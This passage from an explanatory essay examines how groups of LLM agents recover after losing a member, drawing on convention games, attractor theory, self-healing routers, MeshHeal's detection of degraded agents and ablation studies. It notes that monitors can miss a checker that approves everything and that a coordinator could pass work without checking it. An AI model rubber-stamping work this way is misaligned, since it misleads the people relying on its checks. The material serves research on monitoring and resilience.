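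A steady outcome can therefore mislead an observer about the basin around it. Riedl and Rosas suggest that telling agents in the number game to think about one another moved the groups into "a deep basin of attraction". Their evidence is that the groups' behaviour over time became more predictable. This is consistent with a deep basin, but the experiment did not push the groups out of their state to see whether they returned to it.

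### Replications and a dispute

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar takeover, in which six committed agents in a group of 24 completely overturned an established convention within 162 interactions, or about 13 per agent. The study also shows that agents can agree without any group process. With five of its models, the agents matched in all of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list, because they shared a habit of choosing it from the start. That habit can't explain the results of Flint Ashery and colleagues, who shuffled the list for each agent at every interaction.

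*Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) extends the game to groups that mix different models. Its agents tend to assert the name that is most common in their memory, and larger models do so more strongly. The group behaves as though it were moving downhill on an energy landscape whose lowest point is the strongest model's name. If that is right, the landscape depends on which models are present, so removing the strongest one could lead the group to a different name, even if the other agents kept the same rule.

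Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the original groups organised themselves at all. They point out that the simulation code makes agents keep only the name they last matched on, which automatically makes further matches more likely. They also suspect that the models' training data described such games. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move.

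In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli argue that knowing the best move for two players would not produce agreement among 24 agents. If every agent kept the first name that succeeded, different pairs would settle on different names. All the models they asked also answered that they were playing against one opponent. An agent reproducing a memorized outcome would have no reason to abandon an established convention when a committed minority appeared.

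The reply gives good reason to think that the agents respond to what they have recently seen. But agents in the majority example do too, and they never depart from their rule. An agent that learned its strategy from a textbook would restore a convention just as one that worked the strategy out itself would. So whether the rule changed matters more for explaining a recovery than where the rule came from.

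*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) notes that LLM agents can behave inconsistently in social simulations, and uses simple programmed agents so that every mechanism is visible. Experimenters who use LLM agents have to check that the agents kept following the same rule.

### Is a return already optimization?

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. By this definition, a group that reliably returns to a state is optimizing for it, whether or not its members know. Flint deliberately avoids asking which part of the system does the optimizing.

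One of Flint's examples is a program of a few lines that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct it. Flint takes the basin to include every number that the computer can represent, but it is smaller than that. The program minimises (x² − 2)², which is also zero at −√2, so overwriting the estimate with −1 produces the wrong root. If someone overwrites it with 100, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

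Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies as an optimizing system, but he says optimization comes in degrees. He imagines adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Gravity alone can bring the ball back after someone moves it, but a barrier across the slope would stop it. A capable robot would lift the ball over the barrier. The system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance, so Flint considers it a stronger optimizing system. It is also easier to redirect, because a tiny change to the robot's memory can give it a new target, whereas redirecting the ball without the robot would mean reshaping the valley.

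In a review published with the essay, the reviewer objects that this is the familiar idea of an attractor and that it leaves out learning. The reviewer says an agent must be able to steer towards a goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, bacteria would count as optimising for infection, and runaway global warming as optimising for higher temperatures.

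Flint's definition helps describe how robust a system is, but it does not distinguish between explanations of a recovery. In another of his examples, a team of builders put up new walls after someone knocks theirs down overnight. The builders and the marble both count as optimizing systems, although only the builders could change their method. The barrier is the more informative part of his argument because it blocks the usual path, like the card that William James put between the filings and the magnet.

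The convention groups would probably fail such a test. If only two names were available and an experimenter blocked every message containing A, agents following the majority rule would settle on B and would not try to send A in another form. Once committed agents have moved a group to B, the same rule keeps the group there. Each agent may well be pursuing points for matching its current partner, but agreement across the whole group is a by-product, since nothing in the prompt rewards it and the agents do not assume that a group exists.

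### The signature of an attractor

After a disturbance that leaves it inside the basin of attraction, a group with an attractor returns to its old state, and the agents' choices during the recovery fit the rule they followed before. An experimenter can check this by comparing how agents respond to each situation during the recovery with how they respond to it in undisturbed runs. The agents may do things that are rare in normal operation, because the disturbance puts them in rare situations, but they should respond to each situation with the usual probabilities.

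The time a group takes to return should depend on how far it was displaced. In the majority example, it takes two rounds after 10 replacements and twelve after 49. If the experimenter lets the group settle and then displaces it by the same amount again, the second return should take about as long as the first. A faster second return suggests that the agents learned something, provided their memories had time to clear. In the experiments by Flint Ashery and colleagues, five further interactions were enough to clear an earlier disturbance from an agent's memory. Agents that keep permanent notes may never return to their starting state, even when the outcome does.

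Near the edge of the basin, a group recovers slowly, and a slightly larger disturbance stops it from recovering at all. Removing copies or voters usually lowers a group's score gradually, but the majority group recovers completely from 49 replacements and, apart from the effects of chance, permanently loses its convention after 51, because the rule then holds it in its new state. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described systems that instead change their own rules until they find a new stable arrangement, so a removal that pushes a group out of its basin can reveal more than one that leaves it inside.

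## How agents find a new route after a loss

When a group has no spare copies left and its usual rules no longer lead back to the old state, it can recover only if the remaining agents change what they do to replace the missing agent's contribution and still reach the same outcome. Some groups follow a rule that a designer wrote in advance, while others work out a new procedure after the loss. How much we can learn about a group's goals from its recovery depends largely on which of these happened.

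### The steps of rerouting

To reroute, the agents have to notice the loss, work out what is missing, come up with alternatives, choose one to try, and check whether it restores the outcome. Different agents can carry out different steps, and if an attempt fails, they may have to return to an earlier step.

If the checker disappears from the news service and nobody notices, the writer keeps sending it drafts and no reports appear. A monitor that checks for a regular signal would detect this loss, but it would miss a checker that answers promptly and approves everything. Engineers call the second problem a *gray failure*, meaning that a component still responds but does its work badly. The group can also make the opposite mistake, a false alarm, and stop using a healthy agent after a few unlucky results.

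Agents that know the checker is gone may still misjudge what it contributed. If they decide that only the approval message is missing, the coordinator can start sending approvals without checking the drafts, and reports will appear on time but with errors. If the writer can't think of another route, it may just resend the same draft, which helps after a brief network fault but not after a removal. And if the agents have several ideas but don't settle on one, the researcher and the coordinator may each wait for the other to start checking.

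If nobody checks the result, a failed repair can look like a successful one. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a customer-service workflow whose programmers had written a fallback for each single failure they expected. In one scenario, the email and text-message services were both down, and the workflow issued a refund, skipped the notification, and finished without reporting an error.

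### Rules that recompute a route

The simplest kind of rerouting uses a fixed rule for all of these steps. Bholani's own system does this for a single agent that uses several outside tools. A programmer draws the tools as a graph, with arrows showing which tool can follow which, and gives each connection a numerical weight. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the path with the lowest total weight, then selects the route.

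To process a refund, the agent normally looks up the order, pays through the payment service Stripe and emails the customer, along a route with a total weight of 4. If Stripe and email both fail, a monitor detects the errors, and the router sets the weight of every connection to those tools to infinity. It then reruns the algorithm from the current point. On the new route, which has a weight of 6, the agent pays through Razorpay, another payment service, and sends a text message. The router consults a language model only when no path is left, for example because every payment service is down. The model then picks a lesser goal, which may be sensible but isn't a recovery, because the outcome has changed.

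The router handled all 19 of Bholani's test scenarios with 9 calls to a language model. ReAct, a common design in which the model reasons before each action, also handled all 19 but made 123 calls. The workflow with prewritten fallbacks handled 16. Bholani simulated both the tools and the model, so the test compares the control logic and does not show that a real model would find the alternatives.

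In the scenario where email failed after the refund had gone through, the router and ReAct both switched to text messages. The router recomputed a path, while ReAct made five model calls. Someone who saw only the new route could not have told which process had produced it.

MeshHeal, the system from Chen and colleagues, applies recomputation to a group of agents and is designed for gray failures. Each task needs two abilities, and no single agent has both. The task starts with a random agent, which does any part it can and passes the rest towards the nearest agent with a missing ability. Agents find the way using their distance to each ability, which is 0 for an agent that has the ability and otherwise one more than the smallest distance among its neighbours.

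The system responds to bad work as follows:

1. Before the group uses an output, a neighbour with the relevant abilities scores it three times on a scale from 0 to 1. If the median score is 0.40 or lower, or the scores disagree strongly, two reviewers score it separately, read each other's explanations and score it again.
2. If their average is still 0.40 or lower, the reviewers write corrections, and a merged version replaces the output.
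3. The agent's score also goes into a record. A detector calculates how far it fell short of what healthy neighbours usually get for the same kind of work, and averages the last eight shortfalls.
4. A large average puts the agent on watch, so that all its work gets two reviewers. Two very large averages in a row isolate it. The other agents then treat it as having no abilities and recompute their distances, although it can still pass on messages.
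5. After ten tasks, the isolated agent becomes eligible for a trial task, which two reviewers score. A good enough result returns it to watch, and another can return it to normal work.

"Large" is relative to the variation among healthy agents. The detector calculates

z = (agent's average shortfall − healthy median) / max(healthy spread, 0.10),

where the healthy median is the middle value of the healthy neighbours' average shortfalls, and the spread is the distance from that median down to the 25th percentile. The agent goes on watch at z = 1.2, and two consecutive values of 2 or more isolate it.

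Chen and colleagues found that outputs scored 0.89 on average for healthy agents and 0.08 for degraded ones. Suppose an agent with eight normal results starts scoring 0.08, while the median shortfall among healthy agents is 0 and the spread is below 0.10. The first bad output raises the agent's average shortfall to 0.81/8, or about 0.10, so z is about 1.0 and nothing changes. The second raises z to about 2.0, which puts the agent on watch. The third raises it to about 3.0, and the agent is isolated.

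Agents then reroute using these distances, and none of them needs a map of the whole network. Suppose agents A, B, C and D stand in a row, and B and D can check drafts. A's distance to checking is 1. If the group isolates B, the distances become 1 for C, 2 for B and 3 for A, so A's drafts now pass through B and C to reach D.

### How well recomputation works

Chen and colleagues tested the system on groups of six agents. After 252 tasks, they switched two of the agents to a much weaker model for another 252. They used different models to control the agents' abilities because prompts had done little to limit what agents could do. The table gives averages over three benchmarks, with five runs on each.

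| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy with two degraded agents | Tokens per task with two degraded agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 0.831 | 0.839 | 51,000 |
| Symphony | 0.827 | 0.807 | 115,000 |
| SAC | 0.822 | 0.746 | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 0.800 | 0.653 | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 0.729 | 0.557 | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 0.787 | 0.424 | 15,000 |

The two phases used different questions, so MeshHeal's small rise does not mean that the degraded agents helped. In networks of 96 to 576 agents, the system isolated all of the degraded agents, which made up a third of each network.

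In another experiment, on mathematics problems, the two agents degraded and recovered at different times. MeshHeal isolated one after an average of 8 tasks and the other after 12, and returned them to normal work about 45 tasks after their models had recovered. None of the other systems fully isolated either agent. Symphony, which runs several plans in parallel and takes a vote, still preserved the outcome almost as well as MeshHeal did by rerouting. It scored 0.806 over all the tasks after the first degradation, against 0.812 for MeshHeal, but used more than twice as many tokens.

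Some of MeshHeal's resilience comes from mechanisms other than rerouting. When the researchers stopped reviewers from replacing bad outputs but left detection and rerouting in place, accuracy with degraded agents fell by 0.056 on the reasoning benchmark. The researchers also made sure that two healthy agents held every ability of the degraded pair. Since tasks start with random agents, those healthy agents had almost certainly been doing the same kinds of work before the degradation. So MeshHeal probably moved work between existing routes more than it opened new ones.

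Bholani's router switches to tools that it never uses in normal operation. These tools are standbys, because the programmer put them in the graph as backups. The router improves on an ordinary standby because it can combine these tools into a complete path whenever the failures leave one open.

### Responses learned before the loss

Training can also prepare a group for a loss. Suppose a developer trains the news agents over thousands of runs, removing a random member in many of them and rewarding accurate reports. The researcher may learn to recalculate the figures whenever the checker has been silent for two minutes. That response becomes part of its *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses actions based on what it observes. If someone removes the checker after training, the researcher starts recalculating once two minutes have passed.

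No programmer wrote this response. The search for alternatives took place during training, though an observer who had not seen the training might think the researcher had just invented the response. It may work well for losses like those in the training runs and fail for others. For instance, if the source files disappear along with the checker, the researcher can no longer recalculate the figures, and the policy may contain no better response.

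It is hard to know which losses are familiar to language models. Their training text presumably includes many accounts of how organisations cover for absent staff. If the agents propose an independent recalculation, they may be adapting a known practice, even though no developer trained them on the loss of a checker. They would still have had to recognise that the practice fitted their situation and agree on who would do the recalculation.

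### A search that starts after the loss

A group can also wait until its old response fails before looking for a new one. In the 1940s, W. Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat that did this without planning or understanding. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952).

The homeostat had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet. The position of each magnet affected the currents that moved the others. While the magnets stayed near the centre, the connections did not change, and the magnets returned to the centre after small disturbances. If a magnet moved too far, a switch in its unit stepped to another of 25 positions, which changed how the unit responded to the others. The switches kept stepping until the magnets settled near the centre again.

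The switch positions followed no plan, so the machine tried settings blindly. Four switches with 25 positions each allow 390,625 combinations. If one combination in fifty were stable and the machine tried them at random, it would need fifty attempts on average. When Ashby reversed connections between units, the machine found new settings that worked. It also found a new setting after he joined two of the magnets so that they had to move together.

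Ashby called this *ultrastability*. An ultrastable system changes its own rules when an important quantity leaves its acceptable range, and stops changing them when the quantity returns to that range.

The difference between this and an ordinary attractor depends partly on what counts as the rules. If the switch positions are part of the machine's state, the whole homeostat follows one unchanging rule, which is to step the switch whenever a magnet strays too far, and its stable settings are attractors. But the machine still comes to respond to disturbances differently than before, so a prediction based on its old responses would fail.

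Blind search quickly becomes impractical as a group grows. Suppose five agents each have ten possible procedures and only one combination works. If the agents can test only the whole group's outcome, they may have to try all 100,000 combinations. If each agent can test its own procedure separately, they need at most 50 trials. Working out what is missing also narrows the search, because a good diagnosis tells the agents which parts they can leave alone.

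Language-model agents can propose plausible alternatives, so they don't have to try options at random. The news agents can reason that a useful check must involve the original sources, and reject an extra spelling check without trying it. They still have to find out whether the new procedure catches errors.

### Would the behaviour change if its effects did?

All of these mechanisms can produce a new route, so we need a further test of whether the system uses the route for the sake of the outcome. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes one by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it is not an agent by this definition because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

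Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. There is cheese on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If the mouse chooses left, the probability is 0.30. If the ice changes so that p = 0.25, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left. It should also choose left if the ice stays as it was but the cheese is usually on the left.

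The mouse has to be able to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish between altering a single event and altering a *mechanism*, the lasting relationship that produces such events. The mouse has no reason to change its policy because it slipped once, but it does if the ice has changed for good.

They also ask which results the agent values for their own sake. The mouse cares about its position only as a means to the cheese, so it would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

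An experimenter could apply the same reasoning to the news agents after they adopt the recalculation check, by changing the source files so that the check misses many errors and letting the agents see readers' complaints. Agents that use the check to keep reports accurate should replace it, while agents that are following a fallback rule will probably keep using it.

### From several agents to one

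Jørgensen and colleagues extend this approach to groups. In their models, every ordinary variable, such as an action or a reward, has a *mechanism variable* that specifies how it depends on its causes. An action's mechanism variable is its policy. A utility is a numerical measure of how good a result is. A policy responds rationally to a utility if it gives the highest expected utility under every setting of the other mechanisms.

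By this definition alone, even the rock would count as an agent, because whatever it does is optimal if every result has the same utility. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore add a condition of *non-triviality*, which requires the behaviour to differ between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

One test of whether several agents amount to a single agent compares a detailed model of the members with a simpler model of one agent. After changing a mechanism in the detailed model, we can calculate what the members do and translate the result into the simple model's terms. We can also translate the change first and then calculate what the single agent does. The simple model is a valid *abstraction* if both methods give the same result for every change the translation covers.

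The actor-critic method, in which the actor seeks high ratings and the critic seeks accurate ones, passes this test. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. Otherwise, each action leads to state 0. The chance of a reward is 0.1 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic rates the actions at

action 0: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

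action 1: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

The actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the critic's ratings swap too, and the actor chooses action 0. A single agent that maximised the reward directly would make the same choices as the pair in both cases. But if the critic's ratings didn't change with the rewards, the actor would still choose action 1, so adapting to the reward requires both the actor and the critic. Kenton and colleagues suggested describing the pair as a single agent, and Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that this description is a valid abstraction.

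They also proved that a group cannot be a non-trivial collective agent if the policies that make up its decision stay the same under every change to the other mechanisms. The proof assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to one in the detailed model, and that the translation between the models preserves all the information on which the group's decision depends.

Members that share a goal may still fail to act as one agent. In another example, two agents receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose option 0, 2 if both choose option 1, and 0 if they differ. If both start with option 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there indefinitely. A single agent controlling both choices would pick option 1. After a removal, a group may get stuck in the same way, even though every member wants the same outcome, because no member can start a better route alone.

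### Whose adaptation is it?

A rule that recomputes paths is the hardest case to classify. Arguably, the designer did the adapting and the rule only carries it out. Bholani's programmer had to list the tools, decide which could replace which, and set their costs. The router followed the same algorithm before and after the failure.

Kenton and colleagues similarly say that a thermostat is not an agent by their definition, because it would not adapt if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by reward). The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy no longer adapts.

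However, the programmer did not have to choose a path for each possible failure. Eight tools, each either working or broken, have 256 possible combinations, and the router finds a path for any combination that allows one. It changes its path because the old one no longer leads to the goal. The router can't be disqualified on the grounds that its algorithm existed before the failure, because a language model's weights did too, and by that standard no trained system could adapt after its training.

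The formal criterion doesn't settle the matter by itself, because the answer depends on how one models the router. If one treats a tool's status as information that the router reads, and the router's policy as "take the cheapest working path", the policy never changes. If one instead treats the way a tool affects the task as a mechanism, and the chosen path as the policy, the policy changes whenever a tool on the path fails. In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey wrote that the criterion works well on models whose variables divide neatly into ordinary variables and mechanisms. Systems that update themselves while they run often don't divide so neatly.

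The systems differ in which changes they can handle without their designer's help. If Stripe stops responding, the router finds another path on its own. But if Razorpay started confirming refunds that it never paid, the router would keep using it until someone corrected the graph. MeshHeal responds to a wider range of problems because its agents review the content of the work, but it can still send tasks only to agents that have declared the right abilities.

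A recomputed path is modest evidence of a goal. It shows that someone has organised the system to reach a certain endpoint despite certain failures. The evidence is stronger when agents respond to a loss no one anticipated with a procedure no one listed, and would change that procedure if it stopped producing the outcome, because the designer's choices then explain less of the recovery.

### When one agent does the replanning

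In many groups, a single coordinator assigns all the work. If the agent that checks the work is removed and the coordinator devises a new check, the group has changed its route, but the coordinator may be the only member that pursued the outcome. The others may have followed their new instructions just as they followed the old ones.

There is still a case for crediting the group. The coordinator may have learned of the loss from the writer, and it needs the researcher to recalculate the figures. Treating the group as a single agent may also predict its behaviour very well, but Jørgensen and colleagues' work on voting suggests that good predictions don't show how widely a group shares its goal.

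One simulation modeled five countries whose 1,000 citizens had different preferences about pollution. When each country adopted its median vote, treating the countries as single agents reduced the prediction error by 88.6% compared with a baseline that ignored changes in citizens' preferences. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the single-agent model did 9.3% worse than the baseline, because a different citizen could decide each time. With one permanent dictator, the single-agent model would be exact, since citizens and countries had preferences of the same mathematical form. A country can therefore look like a perfectly unified agent because one person makes all its decisions.

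In Chen and colleagues' comparison, the researchers degraded two agents in the AutoGen group, one of which was its compulsory manager. On the mathematics tasks, the group's accuracy was 0.659 when only the other agent was degraded and 0.135 when only the manager was. It returned to 0.770 once both had recovered. The experiment shows how heavily a group's performance can depend on one member, but it did not test whether the manager could replan.

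If a coordinator does all the replanning, it is safer to attribute the goal to the coordinator and describe the other members as the means it uses. Saying that the group pursues the outcome requires evidence that other members would also notice a loss and respond to it. An experimenter can test for this by removing the coordinator.

### The signature of adaptive rerouting

After adaptive rerouting, the remaining agents respond differently to situations they also faced before the loss. For example, an agent that used to forward drafts now checks them against sources. The change depends on the loss, so it should appear less often in similar runs where no agent is removed.

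The group also reaches the outcome by a route that was not in use before. Language-model agents vary their behaviour even when no member is removed, so an experimenter needs many undisturbed runs to show that a route is new. A route that appears in 5% of normal runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in any of twenty runs, and about a 5% chance of not appearing in any of sixty. The experimenter can also check records of the agents' instructions and training for a prepared fallback.

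Recovery times should vary more when agents have to search for a new procedure than when they have a prepared fallback, which should take roughly the same time in every run. If each new procedure they try has a one-in-three chance of working, a third of the groups will recover at the first attempt, but about 13% will need more than five.

Finally, the new route must produce the same outcome as the old one. If the news agents start publishing only short items that need no checking, the number of reports may recover while the service gets worse. Whether that counts as a recovery depends on the outcome the experimenter chose before the removal, so the experimenter should not redefine it afterwards to fit the results.

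## Comparing a group that can respond with one that cannot

When the news agents keep publishing after losing their checker, some of the reports may come from work the others were already doing and some from their reaction to the loss. An experimenter can measure these separately with a *replay control*, which compares the real group with a version that cannot react. This is possible with software agents because a computer can record everything they send and do, then play it back with one agent missing.

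### Three runs of the same jobs

The control consists of three runs:

1. **Intact run.** The whole group does the jobs. The experimenter records every agent's outputs and scores the results.
2. **Replay run.** The experimenter deletes one agent's outputs from the recording and plays back everyone else's exactly as they were. The other agents can't notice the loss or do anything about it. Whatever turns their outputs into a result, such as a vote count or an automatic test, runs again on what is left.
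3. **Live run.** The experimenter returns the group to the moment of the removal, takes out the same agent and lets the others carry on freely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the group has 100 company reports to produce and a simple program posts any draft with at least one approval. The checker approves good drafts. The researcher also approves some of them, because it happens to check every draft about finance. With everyone present, the program posts 90 accurate reports. In the replay run, the checker's approvals are missing, but 50 of those 90 drafts also have the researcher's approval, so the program still posts them. In the live run, the remaining agents get 85 accurate reports approved and posted.

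| Run | Checker | Other agents | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Present | Live | 0.90 |
| Replay | Removed | Recorded outputs | 0.50 |
| Live | Removed | Live | 0.85 |

The experimenter can then calculate

direct loss: 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40

recovered by response: 0.85 − 0.50 = 0.35

total loss: 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

The group's response offset about 88% of the direct loss. Someone who compared only the intact and live runs would see a loss of 0.05 and might conclude that the checker hardly mattered.

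### What the three scores can separate

Parallel copies are already working when the removal happens, so they protect the outcome equally well in a replay. If the researcher had approved all 90 drafts, the replay run would also have scored 0.90, leaving nothing for a response to recover. So if the replay score is low and the live score is high, parallel spare capacity can't be the whole explanation.

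The three scores do not show what kind of response the group made, because a standby, an attractor and adaptive rerouting can all produce 0.90, 0.50 and 0.85. A standby that sat idle in the intact run stays idle in the replay, because the recording contains no work by it. The coordinator with the queue habit starts checking only when it sees a backlog, and it cannot react to one in the replay. Agents that would have devised a new check cannot do so either.

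A fourth run can narrow this down by letting the group's fixed rules react while the language models cannot. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, which does most of what this run needs. SymTrace records each request to a language model or tool, together with the reply. During a replay, it reruns the group's ordinary program code, including the scheduler that decides which agent acts next, but answers each request with the recorded reply. Luan and colleagues use it to replay a failed run up to a chosen point, where they apply a repair and let the run continue live.

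A removal experiment could use a similar system to keep replaying the models' recorded replies after the loss, while time limits, failover rules and routing tables ran live. If this run scored 0.75 in the example, fixed rules would account for 0.25 of the recovery and new reasoning by the models for the other 0.10.

The split is less clean if a standby runs on a language model, because it has no recorded replies for work it never did, so the experimenter has to run it live under its prepared instructions. An attractor can also come from the models' habits rather than code, as it did in the groups that settled on a shared name. For such groups, an experimenter could replace the models with tables of their response probabilities, measured before the removal, as *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* did for undisturbed models. If a group using the tables recovers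 as well as one with live agents, the old habits are enough to explain the recovery. This is practical only when agents face few distinct situations.

### Direct and total effects in a neural network

The idea of holding everything else fixed comes from causal analysis. The closest precedent for the replay control is a study of the inner workings of a single language model. Researchers often *ablate*, or disable, part of a network to see what changes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single layers of a model with 7 billion parameters while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played.

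They distinguished two effects of an ablation. The *total effect* is the change in the model's output when every later layer recalculates after the loss. The *direct effect* is the change when every other component keeps the value it had in the intact run. The news agents' live run gives the total effect of losing the checker, and their replay run gives the direct effect.

McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. For most prompts and layers they found the opposite. They illustrate how this can happen with a toy network whose output is

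y = x + f.

Normally x equals the input u, and f is 0. If x takes any other value, f becomes u. With an input of 5, the intact network gives 5 + 0 = 5. Setting x to 0 raises f to 5, so the output is still 5. The total effect is zero, although the direct effect is a loss of 5.

When the researchers ablated middle layers of the real model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost support for the favoured word. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than before, and the rest came from layers that normally reduce support for the word but now reduced it less. The model compensated in this way even though nobody had trained it to cope with missing layers.

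Researchers now apply similar methods to groups of agents. According to *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026), the standard way to measure an event's effect is to rewind the run, edit the event and run the agents again.

### Compensation that was there before the loss

A component may do more after a removal without having reacted to it in any special way. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that apparent self-repair in language models comes from a fixed relationship between components, which is also active when nothing is missing but which researchers notice only when they delete something.

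They tested four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed the strength of their signal in steps. A strength λ of 1 was the normal signal, 0 carried no information about the answer, and −1 was the signal for the opposite answer. Over this range, the contribution of a typical later component followed a straight line:

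E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here *own* is what the component contributes when the main signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed slope. If γ is negative, the component always opposes the main signal. Weakening the signal reduces this opposition, which looks like compensation.

Of the 81 later components the researchers examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the components' behaviour at two others, with a median error of 9% of the response range. If a component had switched on after a serious loss, its response would have stayed level at first and then risen.

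The evidence shows that a full deletion can't distinguish a standing relationship from a special response to loss. But it mainly covers one simple task with a one-word answer, and the line holds only within the signal's natural range. It does not prove that all self-repair works this way, or that McGrath and colleagues saw the same thing in their factual prompts.

The same ambiguity can arise among agents. Suppose the researcher also writes short reports, and its hourly output is always ten minus half the number the writer delivers that hour. A different researcher might write six an hour and add four more only when the writer stops completely.

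| Writer's reports per hour | Researcher with the standing habit | Researcher that steps in |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the experimenter removes the writer, both researchers go from six reports to ten. The difference appears only when the experimenter varies the strength of the removal, for example by giving the writer half or a quarter of its usual assignments. The standing habit should also be visible in the intact group whenever the writer has a slow hour.

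*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can be used for partial removals. The tool can delay, shorten or drop chosen messages, and it records the disturbed run in the same format as a normal one. Tests with it also show that the same disturbance can have very different effects. Delaying one message by a second lengthened a two-agent demonstration by about 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, a larger group that writes software, the same delay added an average of 59 seconds but a median of only 6.6. A few very slow runs evidently raised the average, and some of that slowness may have been ordinary variation. An experimenter who drops half of an agent's messages therefore can't assume that the group has lost half of that agent's contribution.

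A response that switches on suddenly is not necessarily rerouting either. A standby with a time limit also does nothing until the limit passes.

### What counts as removing an agent

Experimenters use "removal" for several procedures. They can delete an agent together with its role, block its messages while it keeps running, or put a different model in the same role. They can also leave the group unchanged and ask a language model to judge how the group would have performed without the agent. These methods can give different results, because a silenced agent may still edit shared files and a replacement still fills the original agent's place in the conversation.

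In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion, judged absence, model replacement and improved prompts on four benchmarks covering planning in Minecraft, office work, web research and programming. Each group had four or five specialised agents running on GPT-5.4, and two of the four arrangements also had an orchestrator that assigned the work. The researchers estimated each agent's importance from 100 tasks per benchmark and ran each configuration three times.

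The judged absences were unreliable. On PlanCraft, the Minecraft benchmark, the judge's predictions were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases when checked against actual runs of the smaller group. In most of these errors, the judge predicted success but the group failed. GPT-5.4, a stronger judge, was no more accurate than GPT-5-mini and overestimated the smaller groups by more. Overestimating is the worse error for a study of recovery, because it makes groups look more resilient than they are.

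Deletion and replacement also led to different estimates of which agents mattered. Lu and colleagues measured how evenly importance was spread across agents, on a scale where 1 means that every agent matters equally. In PlanCraft groups whose agents communicated only through an orchestrator, the score was 0.580 for deletion and 0.929 for replacement. Such a group may be unable to run without an orchestrator, but a different model can usually do the orchestrator's job. A large loss after deletion may therefore reflect the importance of the role more than that of the agent that filled it.

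Replacing agents' models and deleting agents can have opposite effects. In MDTeamGPT, a medical group, replacing the models behind three agents raised the score on ethics questions by 4 percentage points and left diagnostic accuracy unchanged. Deleting three agents, chosen by the corresponding ranking for deletion, lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

Deleting one agent at a time also hid some contributions. In the office-work groups, two agents had the same role handling customer records and email. Most single deletions appeared to reduce the full group's performance very little, although the agents did contribute in smaller groups. Removing the agent that ranked highest for deletion even raised success on this benchmark by 3.5 points and cut token use by 26.5%. When a deletion helps in this way, there may be no loss to recover from.

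Lu and colleagues left agents out of the group before it started work, so their deletions show what a smaller group can do without testing how a running group copes when a member disappears.

### Missing from the start or lost midway

Biologists have found that this difference in timing can matter a great deal. A gene *knockout* is a permanent mutation, so the animal develops without the gene's normal product. A *knockdown* temporarily blocks the product in an animal whose gene is intact. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) describes a study of the zebrafish gene *egfl7* in which mutants compensated for the loss but knockdown animals did not.

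*Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* (Sztal, McKaige and colleagues, 2018) examines a zebrafish gene for actin, a protein that muscles need. Knocking down the gene damages muscle, but fish with a permanent mutation in it had only mild defects because a related actin gene had become more active.

Apart from timing, a mutation and a knockdown can differ in whether they trigger compensation. According to *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox*, a review, some mutations make cells destroy faulty copies of the gene's instructions, and this destruction sets off the compensation. Because the cells respond to the faulty instructions rather than to the shortage of protein, a knockdown can cause the same shortage without triggering the response. The review also reports that compensation can vary with age, appearing in older fish but not in younger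 ones.

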